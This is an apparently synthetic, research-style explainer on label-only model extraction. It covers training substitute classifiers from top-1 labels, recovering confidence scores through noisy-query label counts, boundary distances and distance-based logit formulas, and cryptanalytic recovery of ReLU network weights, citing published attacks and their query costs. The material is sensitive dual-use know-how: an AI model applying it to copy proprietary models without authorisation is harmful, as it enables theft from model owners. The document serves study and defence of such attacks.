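# Label-only model extraction: recovering confidence scores from top-1 predictions by occlusion and prototype distances

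## Model extraction and what a bare label leaves out

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model through its query interface. A company trains a classifier, keeps the parameters and training data private, and lets customers send inputs and receive predictions. Someone who collects enough of those predictions can use them to train a second model that behaves much like the first. The original is the *target model* (victim, oracle or teacher in many papers), and the copy is the *substitute* (clone, surrogate or student).

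In label-only extraction, the interface returns only the name of the most likely class. The target model also computes a confidence score for every class, which shows how close the other classes came, but the interface does not return these scores. Several methods try to estimate them from labels alone. Some count label changes when noise or a patch disturbs the input, some measure how far the input lies from the point where the label changes, and some compare the input with a typical example of each class.

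*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five prediction services, four of which returned confidence scores (the probabilities a model assigns to classes) along with labels. These scores let an attacker copy a model with few queries. Logistic regression, for instance, turns a weighted sum of $d$ input features into a probability, so each returned probability gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the bias, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for them. The paper also tested the obvious countermeasure, withholding the scores. Its label-only attacks still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

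### Training a substitute

Prediction services usually charge per query and expose only inputs and outputs (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The attacker therefore has a *query budget*, a maximum number of inputs to send. The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs, sends as many as the budget allows, and stores each one with the target's answer in a *transfer set*. They then train the substitute on this set with ordinary supervised learning, using the target's answers in place of true labels. Many attacks repeat these steps, using the current substitute to choose which inputs to send next.

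The inputs need not resemble the target's training data. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew on 1.2 million unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection, to copy several classifiers, including ones for house numbers and bird species. They increased the number of queries in ten steps from 100 to 30,000 and retrained the substitute from scratch at each step.

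A separate line of work solves for the target's parameters instead of training a substitute. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, did this from labels alone and reached over 98% label agreement on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Researchers routinely apply substitute training to much larger networks, and recovered scores would be useful for it because they can serve as training targets.

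### From logits to labels

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes first computes one real number per class, the *logits* $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which equals 1 in ordinary use. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together without changing the order of the classes. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T=1$, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=4$.

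A *soft label* is the whole vector of probabilities, used as a training target. A *hard label* names only the top class. For training, it becomes a one-hot vector, with 1 for that class and 0 for every other. In both cases the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy between the target vector $y$ and the substitute's own probabilities $q$:

$$H(y,q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log q_k$$

With a hard label for class $c$, all terms but one are zero and the loss is $-\log q_c$, which approaches zero only as the substitute's probability for $c$ approaches 1. With a soft label, all the terms count, and the loss is lowest when $q$ equals $y$. At $T=1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the substitute's logit for class $k$ is $q_k - y_k$, so training lowers the logit of a class whose probability is above its target and raises it when the probability is below.

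In an example from *Black-Box Dissector*, a classifier of 200 bird species gave an image a score of 0.1364 for "Anna hummingbird" and 0.1165 for "Common yellowthroat", a difference of only 0.16 in their logits. The other 198 species share the remaining 0.747, less than 0.004 each on average. The label "Anna hummingbird" alone doesn't show that the yellowthroat was a close second, or that the classifier had low confidence in both.

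The hard label is "Anna hummingbird", and it would be the same if the score were 0.99. Suppose that the substitute currently gives the runner-up, the yellowthroat, a probability of 0.05. Under the soft label the gradient for that class is $0.05 - 0.1165 = -0.0665$, so training raises the yellowthroat's logit, whereas under the hard label the gradient is $0.05 - 0 = 0.05$, so training lowers it.

### What an interface can reveal

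Several designs return more than a bare label but less than the full set of scores. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of output. The last column shows each level applied to the bird image.

| Level | What the interface returns | Answer for the bird image |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The most likely class | Anna hummingbird |
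| Label and score | That class and its score | Anna hummingbird, 0.1364 |
| Top-$k$ scores | The $k$ highest classes and their scores | For $k=2$, also Common yellowthroat, 0.1165 |
| Scores | The scores of all classes | 200 probabilities |
| Logits | The raw values before the softmax | 200 real numbers, the top two 0.16 apart |

Some steps between levels add much more information than others. Moving from scores to logits adds little for substitute training, because the logarithms of the scores equal the logits up to a shared constant. The second level shows that the classifier has low confidence about the bird, but only the third shows which species is the rival. The first level shows neither, and *Black-Box Dissector* reports accuracy losses of up to about 30 points for earlier attacks there.

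Label-only interfaces are one of several designs in current use. According to AWS's *DetectLabels*, Amazon's image-labelling service returns many labels with a confidence for each. By default it omits labels under 55%, and the caller can cap the number returned. One example in the documentation gives "flower", "plant" and "tulip" 99.06% each, so the confidences are not softmax probabilities over competing classes.

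Providers of language models face a similar choice about what to expose. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes large-scale copying from such models' answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company protects its models' intermediate reasoning partly because it can contain information that the final answer does not.

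### What the losing classes carry

The idea that losing classes are worth learning from comes from *knowledge distillation*, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The procedure is the same as in extraction, except that the teacher's owner usually runs it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large models into small ones. They observed that a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios among the probabilities of wrong answers show which things resemble which. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes can also mean that the image lies near a decision boundary, where the top label changes.

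Temperature matters here because a well-trained classifier assigns very small probabilities to wrong classes. One handwritten 2 might get $10^{-6}$ for "3" and $10^{-9}$ for "7", and another 2 the reverse. At $T=1$, numbers that small barely affect the cross-entropy. At $T=20$, the probabilities of "3" and "7" for the first 2 rise to about 0.50 and 0.35 times that of "2", which is large enough for the student to match.

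Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels at $T=20$, it made 74. Part of that gain could be from regularization, since the network that made 146 errors was trained without any.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the student trained on a transfer set with no 3s. It made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 3s, mostly because its bias term for "3" was too low. After that term was raised by 3.5, a value chosen to give the best test result, the student misclassified only 14 of the 3s. It must have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits, information that the true labels for those pictures don't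 contain.

An attacker who receives scores can apply a temperature to them by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This does not change a hard label, because 1 and 0 raised to any positive power are still 1 and 0. An attacker who receives only labels therefore needs another source of soft training targets, which recovered scores are meant to provide.

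### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Three measures of a substitute recur in the literature. Write $f(x)$ for the target's label, $\hat f(x)$ for the substitute's, and $y$ for the true label, over $N$ test inputs:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third measure concerns adversarial examples, inputs $x_i'$ that differ slightly from $x_i$ and change a model's label. Given $N$ of them that fool the substitute, transferability is the share that also fool the target:

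$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Accuracy and fidelity differ because targets make mistakes. Take ten test images, of which the target gets the first eight right.

| Model | Images it gets right | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1–8 | 80% | |
| Substitute A, which repeats the target's errors | 1–8 | 80% | 100% |
| Substitute B | 1–10 | 100% | 80% |
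| Substitute C | 3–10 | 80% | 60% |

If the target has accuracy $a$ and the substitute has accuracy $b$, fidelity can range from $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $1-|a-b|$. On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the target in *Black-Box Dissector* had an accuracy of 91.56% and one substitute had 80.47%, so its fidelity had to be between 72.0% and 88.9%. The measured fidelity was 82.14%.

Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a model that does the job, from reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to attack the target. Substitute B is good enough for theft, but substitute A, including its errors, is better for reconnaissance.

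A student's fidelity to its teacher and its test accuracy can move in opposite directions, so showing that a method improves one doesn't show that it improves the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports an experiment in which student and teacher had the same architecture, and adding more synthetic images made the student agree with the teacher more often but lowered its test accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gain from distillation, whereas *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), using a different measure of fidelity, found only a weak one in language models.

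A fidelity of 100% is not always a sensible yardstick. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's exact training set and procedure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The copy still agreed with the target on only about 93.4% of test images, or 93.7% when the random seeds were also the same. The ceiling varies with the task. On house numbers, one of their attacks reached 97.6% with 4,000 queries and a stock of unlabelled images.

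Fidelity in this sense compares only top labels, so two models can agree on every label and still assign quite different probabilities. To compare the probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two score vectors.

### How published attacks differ

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers make different assumptions about what the attacker has. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them by these assumptions. The attacker's data may come from the target's own distribution, from other sources on the same subject, from unrelated images, or from no real images. The target may return labels, scores, or explanations such as saliency maps, which show how much each part of an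 image contributed to a class. The substitute's architecture may or may not match the target's. These categories give 24 combinations, a quarter of which have no papers.

Thirteen of the 47 papers use only labels, and about a dozen more test both labels and scores, so roughly half test the label-only setting. The most common combination of output, data and architecture is labels only, unrelated images and a different architecture, but it appears in at most 11 papers. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that papers can be compared fairly only within one combination. Even then, no metric appears in every paper. Transferability is the hardest to compare, because the largest perturbation allowed ranges from 0.01 in one paper to 0.9 in another.

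The experiments also mostly use small images. All but two of the papers attack classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and none of the 47 papers studies a vision transformer. Most experiments use fewer than 50,000 queries, while attacks without real images usually take millions. The review cites a survey of practitioners in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100, although unlimited access was also common. Extra queries used to estimate an image's scores would count toward any such limit.

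## What labels can and cannot reveal about confidence

Papers on label-only extraction use "confidence" for at least four different quantities. Suppose a target model labels a blurred handwritten digit as "3". The following confidence values for "3" could all be correct at once.

| Quantity | What it is | Value for "3" | Can labels alone give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | The probability that the target computes and withholds | 0.87 | No, not without a further assumption |
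| True class probability | Of all images that look like this one, the share whose writer meant a 3 | 0.70 | No, not without a further assumption |
| Label frequency | The share of slightly altered copies of the image that the target still labels "3" | 0.95 | Yes, by counting |
| Substitute's belief | The probability that the attacker's own model assigns | 0.99 | The attacker can read it off |

A model is *calibrated* when its softmax output matches the true probability on average, so that 87% of the inputs it scores at 0.87 belong to the class. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration, and a classifier can be far more confident than its error rate justifies. The label frequency depends on the attacker's alterations as well as on the target, and heavier alterations usually lower it. The substitute's confidence depends on its training, and training on hard labels pushes it towards 1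 whatever the target's score was.

A label-only method can therefore estimate the label frequency directly. To recover a confidence score, it uses that frequency, or the distance to the decision boundary or to a prototype, as a proxy for the softmax output. How well any of these proxies can approximate the softmax output depends on what the labels determine about it.

### Why labels do not fix the scale

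Write $z(x)$ for the target's logits at input $x$, and imagine a second model whose logits are

$$z'(x) = \lambda(x)\,z(x), \qquad \lambda(x) > 0.$$

The factor $\lambda(x)$ can be constant or vary with the input. Like a temperature, it leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the two models give the same label to every input. An attacker therefore gets the same answers from either model, no matter how many queries they send or how carefully they choose them. Any procedure that turns those answers into scores must return the same scores for both models.

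The softmax outputs of the two models differ. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) gives about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). The top probabilities are 0.20 apart, so any estimate based on labels alone must be wrong by at least 0.10 for one of the two models. Scaling the logits by a factor close to zero brings the top probability close to 1/3, and scaling them by a large factor brings it close to 1. For the classifier of 200 bird species, the label "Anna hummingbird" is compatible with any score between 0.005 and 1.

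*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) notes that one answer from a classifier with $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 7.6 bits for 200 classes. An attacker can collect millions of such answers, but none of them depends on the scale of the logits, so more queries do not help recover it. Finding the decision boundary does not help either. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) points out that a change of label shows only that the top two logits have become equal. Their difference is zero at that point whatever the scale, so the boundary's position does not determine how steeply the scores rise on either side of it.

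Neural networks have other ambiguities that do not affect confidence. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues give this as one reason why nobody can recover a ReLU network's exact weights from its inputs and outputs. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax either. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the softmax but not the labels, so this is the ambiguity that matters for recovered scores.

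### Assumptions that would restore the scale

The argument assumes that the factor can take any positive value at any input, that the attacker sees only labels, and that the attacker controls only the input. Each of these assumptions can fail.

**A known model family.** An attacker who knows what kind of model the target is can rule out most of the factors that vary with the input. In two-class logistic regression, the difference between the logits is $w\cdot x + b$. If the boundary is not empty, any other function of this form with the same sign everywhere must be a constant multiple of this one. Enough labels therefore determine $w$ and $b$ up to one common factor, and an attacker who also knew the length of $w$ could compute every score.

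A neural network's architecture does not normally fix the scale of its logits. Biswas and colleagues show that multiplying the whole output layer by any $\lambda > 0$ changes neither the labels nor the architecture. An attacker who knows the training recipe could train similar models and use the typical size of their logits to guess the target's scale. The guess may be decent, but it is based on the other models and not on the target's labels.

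**A known accuracy.** Suppose an attacker has recovered the logits up to a constant factor and knows that the target is right on 87% of a test set. The average top probability rises steadily as the factor grows, so the attacker can pick the one factor that makes the average 0.87. If every test image had recovered logits of (2, 1, 0), that factor would be about 2.

This works only if the target's average confidence matches its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on labels and is the same at every scale. If the target is overconfident and its top probabilities average 0.99, the procedure still returns an average of 0.87. That average is a better estimate of how often the target is right than the target's own confidence, but it understates the confidence the target computes. Scores built from prototype distances also need a temperature, so they have the same problem.

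Some interfaces have let users add a number, called a bias, to the logit of a chosen output before the model picks one. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the model picks the second class once the user adds more than 1 to its logit. With (4, 2, 0), the user must add more than 2. The bias is in the same units as the logits, so it reveals their scale, which labels alone do not.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a logit bias setting could expose the relative logits of commercial language models, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the disclosure. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that the bias still influenced the output but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. The third-party reference *openai chat completions* lists both the bias setting and log probabilities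 as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. An image classifier that accepts only an image offers no such setting.

### Exact extraction of ReLU networks

Recovering a network's parameters from labels is the most demanding test of what the labels determine, and cryptographers have done it for ReLU networks. While the same neurons stay active, each logit is a linear function of the input, so the decision boundary is flat. It bends where a neuron switches on or off.

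The attack by Carlini and colleagues works from these bends:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the segment between them to find a point on the boundary.
2. Walk along the boundary until it bends. The bend lies on the surface where some neuron switches.
3. Measure the directions of the two flat pieces that meet there. Their intersection has two dimensions fewer than the input space and lies inside the neuron's switching surface. For a first-layer neuron, two different intersections of this kind generally fix that surface, and with it the neuron's weights up to an unknown multiple.
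4. Work out on which side the neuron is active. Later neurons tend to switch sooner on the active side, because the neuron contributes to the change that reaches them. The attack compares the distances to the next such switch at many bends and takes a majority vote.
5. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs of the next one, and repeat.

#### Equivalence up to a factor

The first attack of this kind, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, states the ambiguity of scale in its definition of success. Earlier work had asked for a copy $\hat f$ with the same raw output as the target $f$. Chen and colleagues ask instead for

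$$\hat f(x) = c\,f(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $c > 0$ is a fixed constant. Their networks have two classes and a single output, and the label shows only whether that output is positive. If the target's output is 2, its probability for the positive class is about 0.88. A copy with $c = 1/2$ outputs 1, for a probability of about 0.73, and still counts as a complete success.

Ito and colleagues, whose 2026 attack handles ten classes, define equivalence by the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label. They note that labels cannot determine a common positive multiplier of the logits. Even a perfect attack therefore leaves this multiplier unknown. But it removes the factors that vary with the input, so an attacker could tell, for example, that the top two logits are three times as far apart for one image as for another.

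#### Size and cost

Chen and colleagues attacked networks with about 100,000 parameters but no more than four hidden neurons. Most of the parameters were weights on a very large number of inputs. The attack's computing time grew exponentially with the number of hidden neurons, which ruled out networks with many more of them.

The method of Carlini and colleagues takes polynomial time under its assumptions, and they tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. The test was not purely label-only, because they computed gradients from the network itself, did not count the work of determining which bends belong to the same neuron, and assumed at each layer that they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. The classifier's accuracy was only 52%.

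Later papers addressed some of these gaps and found a new one. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in trained networks are active for almost every input. Such a neuron rarely produces a bend, but ignoring it makes the copy wrong. The number of queries needed to find an input that makes it inactive grows exponentially with depth, so the attack is not always polynomial. They instead infer the neuron's effect from bends produced by the next layer, which makes the copy correct as long as the neuron stays active.

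Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the grouping of bends by neuron. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours with the earlier method. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from about 2 billion label queries. Two other papers improved step 4, finding the active side. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a more accurate vote that avoids an exponential search. The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues reuses the directions measured in step 3, so step 4 needs no extra queries. Given exact values for everything else, it found the active side for 506 of 510 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron.

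That attack is also the first to run from start to finish on trained deep networks using only labels. It needed about 5 billion queries for four hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 106 billion for six, far more than training a substitute usually takes. Its agreement of over 98% was measured on random noise, not images, so it isn't comparable with the fidelity figures of ordinary substitutes.

High agreement does not show that an attack has found the right parameters. When Biswas and colleagues searched for active sides without access to the target's true weights, their attack got more sides wrong, but the finished copies still agreed with the targets on most labels. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies reached only 56% and 58% agreement, even though the attack had access to the targets' internals in earlier stages.

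### Close rivals

The logits (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) rank the classes in the same order, and in both, the second class is half as far behind the first as the third is. An attacker who knew the logits up to a constant factor would know the order and relative gaps of the classes for every input. The attacker would be missing only a temperature, since (4, 2, 0) at $T=2$ gives the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0) at $T=1$.

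This probably matters little for training a substitute, since anyone who distills a model has to choose a temperature anyway. It matters more to an attacker who needs the target's actual scores. Jagielski and colleagues mention membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. This works better when the copy closely reproduces the target's confidence.

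An attacker with a few thousand queries can alter an input and record which other labels appear and how large the alteration had to be. If small changes to the hummingbird image often produce "Common yellowthroat", that label's score is close to the top score. A species that never appears probably has a score further from the top. The attacker cannot recover the logits with this many queries, even up to a scaling factor.

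This inference assumes that the logits change fairly regularly between the original input and the altered ones. Without that assumption, labels do not determine even the order of the losing classes. Two models could agree on every label and still have logits of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) at the same input, as long as the difference between their logits disappears before the input has changed enough for either losing class to win.

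Even with regular logits, closeness in input space is only a rough guide to closeness in score, because the distance to another class's region depends on both the gap between the logits and how fast that gap closes. If the logits are again (2, 1, 0) and the second class gains on the top class by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it takes at least 2 units to catch up. If the third class can gain 4 per unit, it can catch up in half a unit, so its label appears first even though the second class has the higher score.

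## Estimating scores from added noise and distance to the decision boundary

The simplest way to get a score from labels is to query the model with many slightly noisy copies of an input and count how often it returns each label. If the model labels 84 of 100 noisy copies of a digit as "3" and 12 as "8", the attacker records 0.84 for "3" and 0.12 for "8". A second approach is to find the smallest change to the input that produces a different label and convert the size of that change into a score.

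### Label frequencies under noise

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, used label counts in an attack that normally needs scores. Their attacker tries to infer a statistical property of the target's training data, such as the share of women in it. The attacker trains groups of models on datasets with different shares and checks which group's score vectors are closer to the target's. The comparison takes logarithms of the scores, so it fails when a score is exactly 0. For a label-only target, the authors therefore replaced the 0s and 1s of the one-hot vector with 0.01 and 0.99.

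In a second version, they sent ten copies of each input, with Gaussian noise added to every feature, and averaged the labels. The table shows how often the attack picked the right one of two possible training distributions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and property | Real scores | One label | Ten noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, share of women | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
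| Celebrity faces, share of women | 85.3% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Hand X-rays, share below an age threshold | 99.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

The noisy labels recovered about 60% of the loss on the census records but only 20–25% on the other two datasets, and they required ten times as many queries. The frequencies therefore carry some useful information, but the paper doesn't test how close they are to the real scores. Ten copies also give an imprecise estimate. If the true frequency is 0.84, the standard error is about 0.12, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,300 copies.

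### What the frequency measures

Even a perfectly measured frequency depends on the noise. Suppose that the boundary near an input $x$ is flat and lies at distance $d$, and let $n$ be the unit vector that points straight at it. A noisy copy is $x+\sigma g$, where each coordinate of $g$ is an independent standard normal number and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Movement parallel to the boundary cannot change the label, so only the movement along $n$ matters. That movement is $\sigma\, n\cdot g$, and $n\cdot g$ is itself a standard normal number, however many dimensions the input has. The label stays the same as long as the movement is less than $d$:

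$$P(\text{same label}) = P\!\left(n\cdot g < \frac{d}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an input at distance 1, the frequency is 0.98 when $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.84 when $\sigma = 1$, and 0.69 when $\sigma = 2$. The target and the input are the same in all three cases, so if an attacker uses the frequency directly as a confidence score, the score depends partly on the attacker's choice of $\sigma$.

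The attacker can remove this dependence by solving for the distance. If the frequency is $f$, then $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(f)$, so 0.84 at $\sigma=1$ and 0.69 at $\sigma=2$ both give a distance of about 1. Converting this distance to a score requires more information. In two-class logistic regression, the difference between the logits is $\lVert w\rVert d$, and labels do not reveal $\lVert w\rVert$, the length of the weight vector.

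At $d = 3\sigma$, only about one noisy copy in 740 changes its label, so ten copies will almost always agree, and the formula will return an infinite distance. More noise produces more label changes but also takes the copies far from the original. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noise vector is about $55\sigma$ long, but it moves the image only about $\sigma$ towards any one flat boundary. A real boundary is unlikely to stay flat over that distance, and the copies can end up in regions that have little to do with the original image.

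### Recovering a top score from an error rate

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, turned a noise measurement into a complete score vector. Model inversion tries to reconstruct what a class looks like, for example the face of a person whom the target can recognise. Their reconstruction network takes score vectors as input, so with a label-only target they first have to make some:

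1. Gather images of the class that the target returned, add Gaussian noise to them, and measure the target's error rate $\mu$. The noise must be small enough to keep $\mu$ below one half.
2. Convert the error rate into a distance, $d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This is the formula above with $f = 1-\mu$.
3. Train a logistic regression model to separate images of this class from other images, and take the length of its weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert$.
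4. Compute the top score as
$$h = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lVert w\rVert d)}.$$
5. Divide the remaining $1-h$ equally among the other classes.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 1 and the target misclassifies 16% of the noisy images, so the distance to the boundary is about 1. If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 1.5, the top score is 0.82, and in a ten-class problem each of the other nine classes gets 0.02. If $\lVert w\rVert$ is 3, the same error rate gives a top score of 0.95. The error rate does not determine $\lVert w\rVert$, so the attacker takes it from their own model. If a flat boundary separates that model's training images perfectly and training does not penalise large weights, $\lVert w\rVert$ keeps growing as long as training continues, and the recovered score depends on when the attacker stops.

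The distance in step 2 is exact only for a flat boundary. For a curved one, the theorem that Ye and colleagues rely on gives only an upper limit. Step 1 adds noise to other images of the class because an attacker doing model inversion doesn't have the image in question, so the result describes a group of images rather than a particular one. Someone extracting a model does have the image and could add the noise to it directly.

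The equal split in step 5 does not distinguish close rivals from other losing classes. In the hummingbird example, the yellowthroat would get the same score as each of the other 198 losing species. Ye and colleagues also tried dividing the remainder according to distances between classes, but this brought no marked improvement.

The average Euclidean distance between the recovered and real vectors was 0.073 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.095 for a one-hot vector, and 0.013 on MNIST, compared with 0.018. Across four datasets, the recovered vectors were 15–28% closer to the real ones than the one-hot vectors were. This is a real gain, but the test was easy. A one-hot error of 0.095 is only possible if the target's top scores averaged more than 0.90, so most of the CIFAR-10 images had little uncertainty to recover.

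The method also depends on having images from classes the target has learned. When the attacker's photographs showed only people the target had never learned to recognise, the reconstructions all looked like roughly the same average face. Ye and colleagues suspect that the error rates were meaningless for such images.

### Measuring a distance to every rival class

Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, measures a separate distance to each rival class, so the recovered scores can show which rivals are close. "Decision-based" means the target returns only labels. In the main version, the person training the substitute also has the target's training images and their true labels.

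Wang tries three distances between an image of class $m$ and a rival class $n$. The *sample distance* is the distance from the image to the nearest of a set of real images of class $n$, usually 100. It needs no queries and reflects the data rather than the target model.

To measure the *boundary distance*, Wang draws a line from the original image to each of the same images of class $n$ and uses binary search to find the point where the target's label becomes $n$. Each query halves the interval, so 20 queries locate a crossing on a line of length 10 to within 0.00001. The boundary distance for class $n$ is the shortest distance found.

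A crossing on one of these lines is rarely the closest point of class $n$'s region. The *minimal boundary distance* improves on it in three steps:

1. Add 200 small random vectors to the boundary point, one at a time, and query each result. Reverse the vectors that did not produce label $n$, then average all 200. The average points roughly into class $n$'s region.
2. Move the boundary point a short way in that direction.
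3. Search along the line back to the original image for a new crossing, which should be closer than the old one.

These steps repeat until the distance stops falling or the queries run out. Other researchers had developed such searches to find adversarial examples from labels alone.

### Turning distances into logits

Wang sets three requirements for the recovered logits. The image's own class must have the highest logit. A closer rival must have a higher logit than a more distant one. And if one image's distances to its rivals add up to more than another's, its top logit must be higher too. Write $r_n$ for the distance to rival class $n$, and $S=\sum_n 1/r_n$ for the sum over all rivals. Wang's formula is then equivalent to:

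$$a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1}{r_n S^2}\quad\text{for each rival } n$$

A softmax turns these logits into scores. With three rivals at distances 2, 4 and 8, $S$ is 0.875, and the results are:

| Class | Distance | Logit | Score at $T=1$ | Score at $T=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image's own class | | 1.14 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| First rival | 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Second rival | 4 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
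| Third rival | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The formula always meets the second requirement. It meets the first only when there are at least two rivals, because with a single rival both logits equal $r$ and each class gets 0.5. It does not always meet the third. Distances of 1, 10 and 10 add up to 21, more than the 14 in the table, but they give a top logit of 0.83 instead of 1.14 because the nearest rival dominates $S$. This may well be better, since an image very close to one boundary should not get a high score just because other boundaries are far away.

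Doubling every distance doubles every logit, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Changing the units also rescales the logits. For example, storing pixels as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies them by 255. The scores also depend on the number of classes. With nine rivals all at distance 2, the top class scores 0.12 at $T=1$ and 0.18 at $T=0.3$. The temperature therefore has to be set separately, and Wang chose 0.3 after a search over training settings.

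### Results with the original training data

The table shows the test accuracy of substitutes trained in different ways. The substitutes for the first three datasets have half as many convolutional filters as their targets. For Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the target has 34 layers and the substitute has 18. Wang computed the "random scores" from random distances.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Flowers102 |
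|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.33% | 91.63% | 79.30% | 95.07% |
| Substitute without distillation | 99.11% | 90.21% | 77.28% | 92.18% |
| With real scores | 99.33% | 90.82% | 77.81% | 94.05% |
| With random scores | 99.01% | 89.81% | 77.04% | 91.99% |
| With sample distances | 99.15% | 90.86% | 77.66% | 93.18% |
| With boundary distances | 99.51% | 90.68% | 77.92% | 93.30% |
| With minimal boundary distances | 99.52% | 91.45% | 78.30% | 93.77% |

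Scores from minimal boundary distances beat real scores on every dataset except Flowers102. Random scores did worse than no distillation, so softening the targets arbitrarily doesn't help. Wang suggests that distances to the boundary may sometimes contain more information than the softmax output.

The experiments don't establish that, because Wang used a temperature of 20 for the real scores and the tuned value of 0.3 for the recovered ones. At temperature $T$, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to a logit is $(q-y)/T$, so a high temperature weakens the influence of the soft labels unless the training compensates for it. The loss in the paper doesn't, so if the code follows it, the real scores influenced training much less than the recovered scores did.

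Wang also tried different numbers of queries for the minimal boundary distance and reported the best test accuracy, which favours that method. On CIFAR-10, it beat real scores by 0.49 points, or 49 of the 10,000 test images. Some of that margin could come from choosing the best result, although each result covers five runs.

Every substitute in the table also learned from the true labels of the target's own training images. That is why, even without distillation, the CIFAR-10 substitute is only two points below the target. Most attackers have neither the images nor the true labels, so these figures measure how much recovered scores add to ordinary training, not how well the scores work in extraction.

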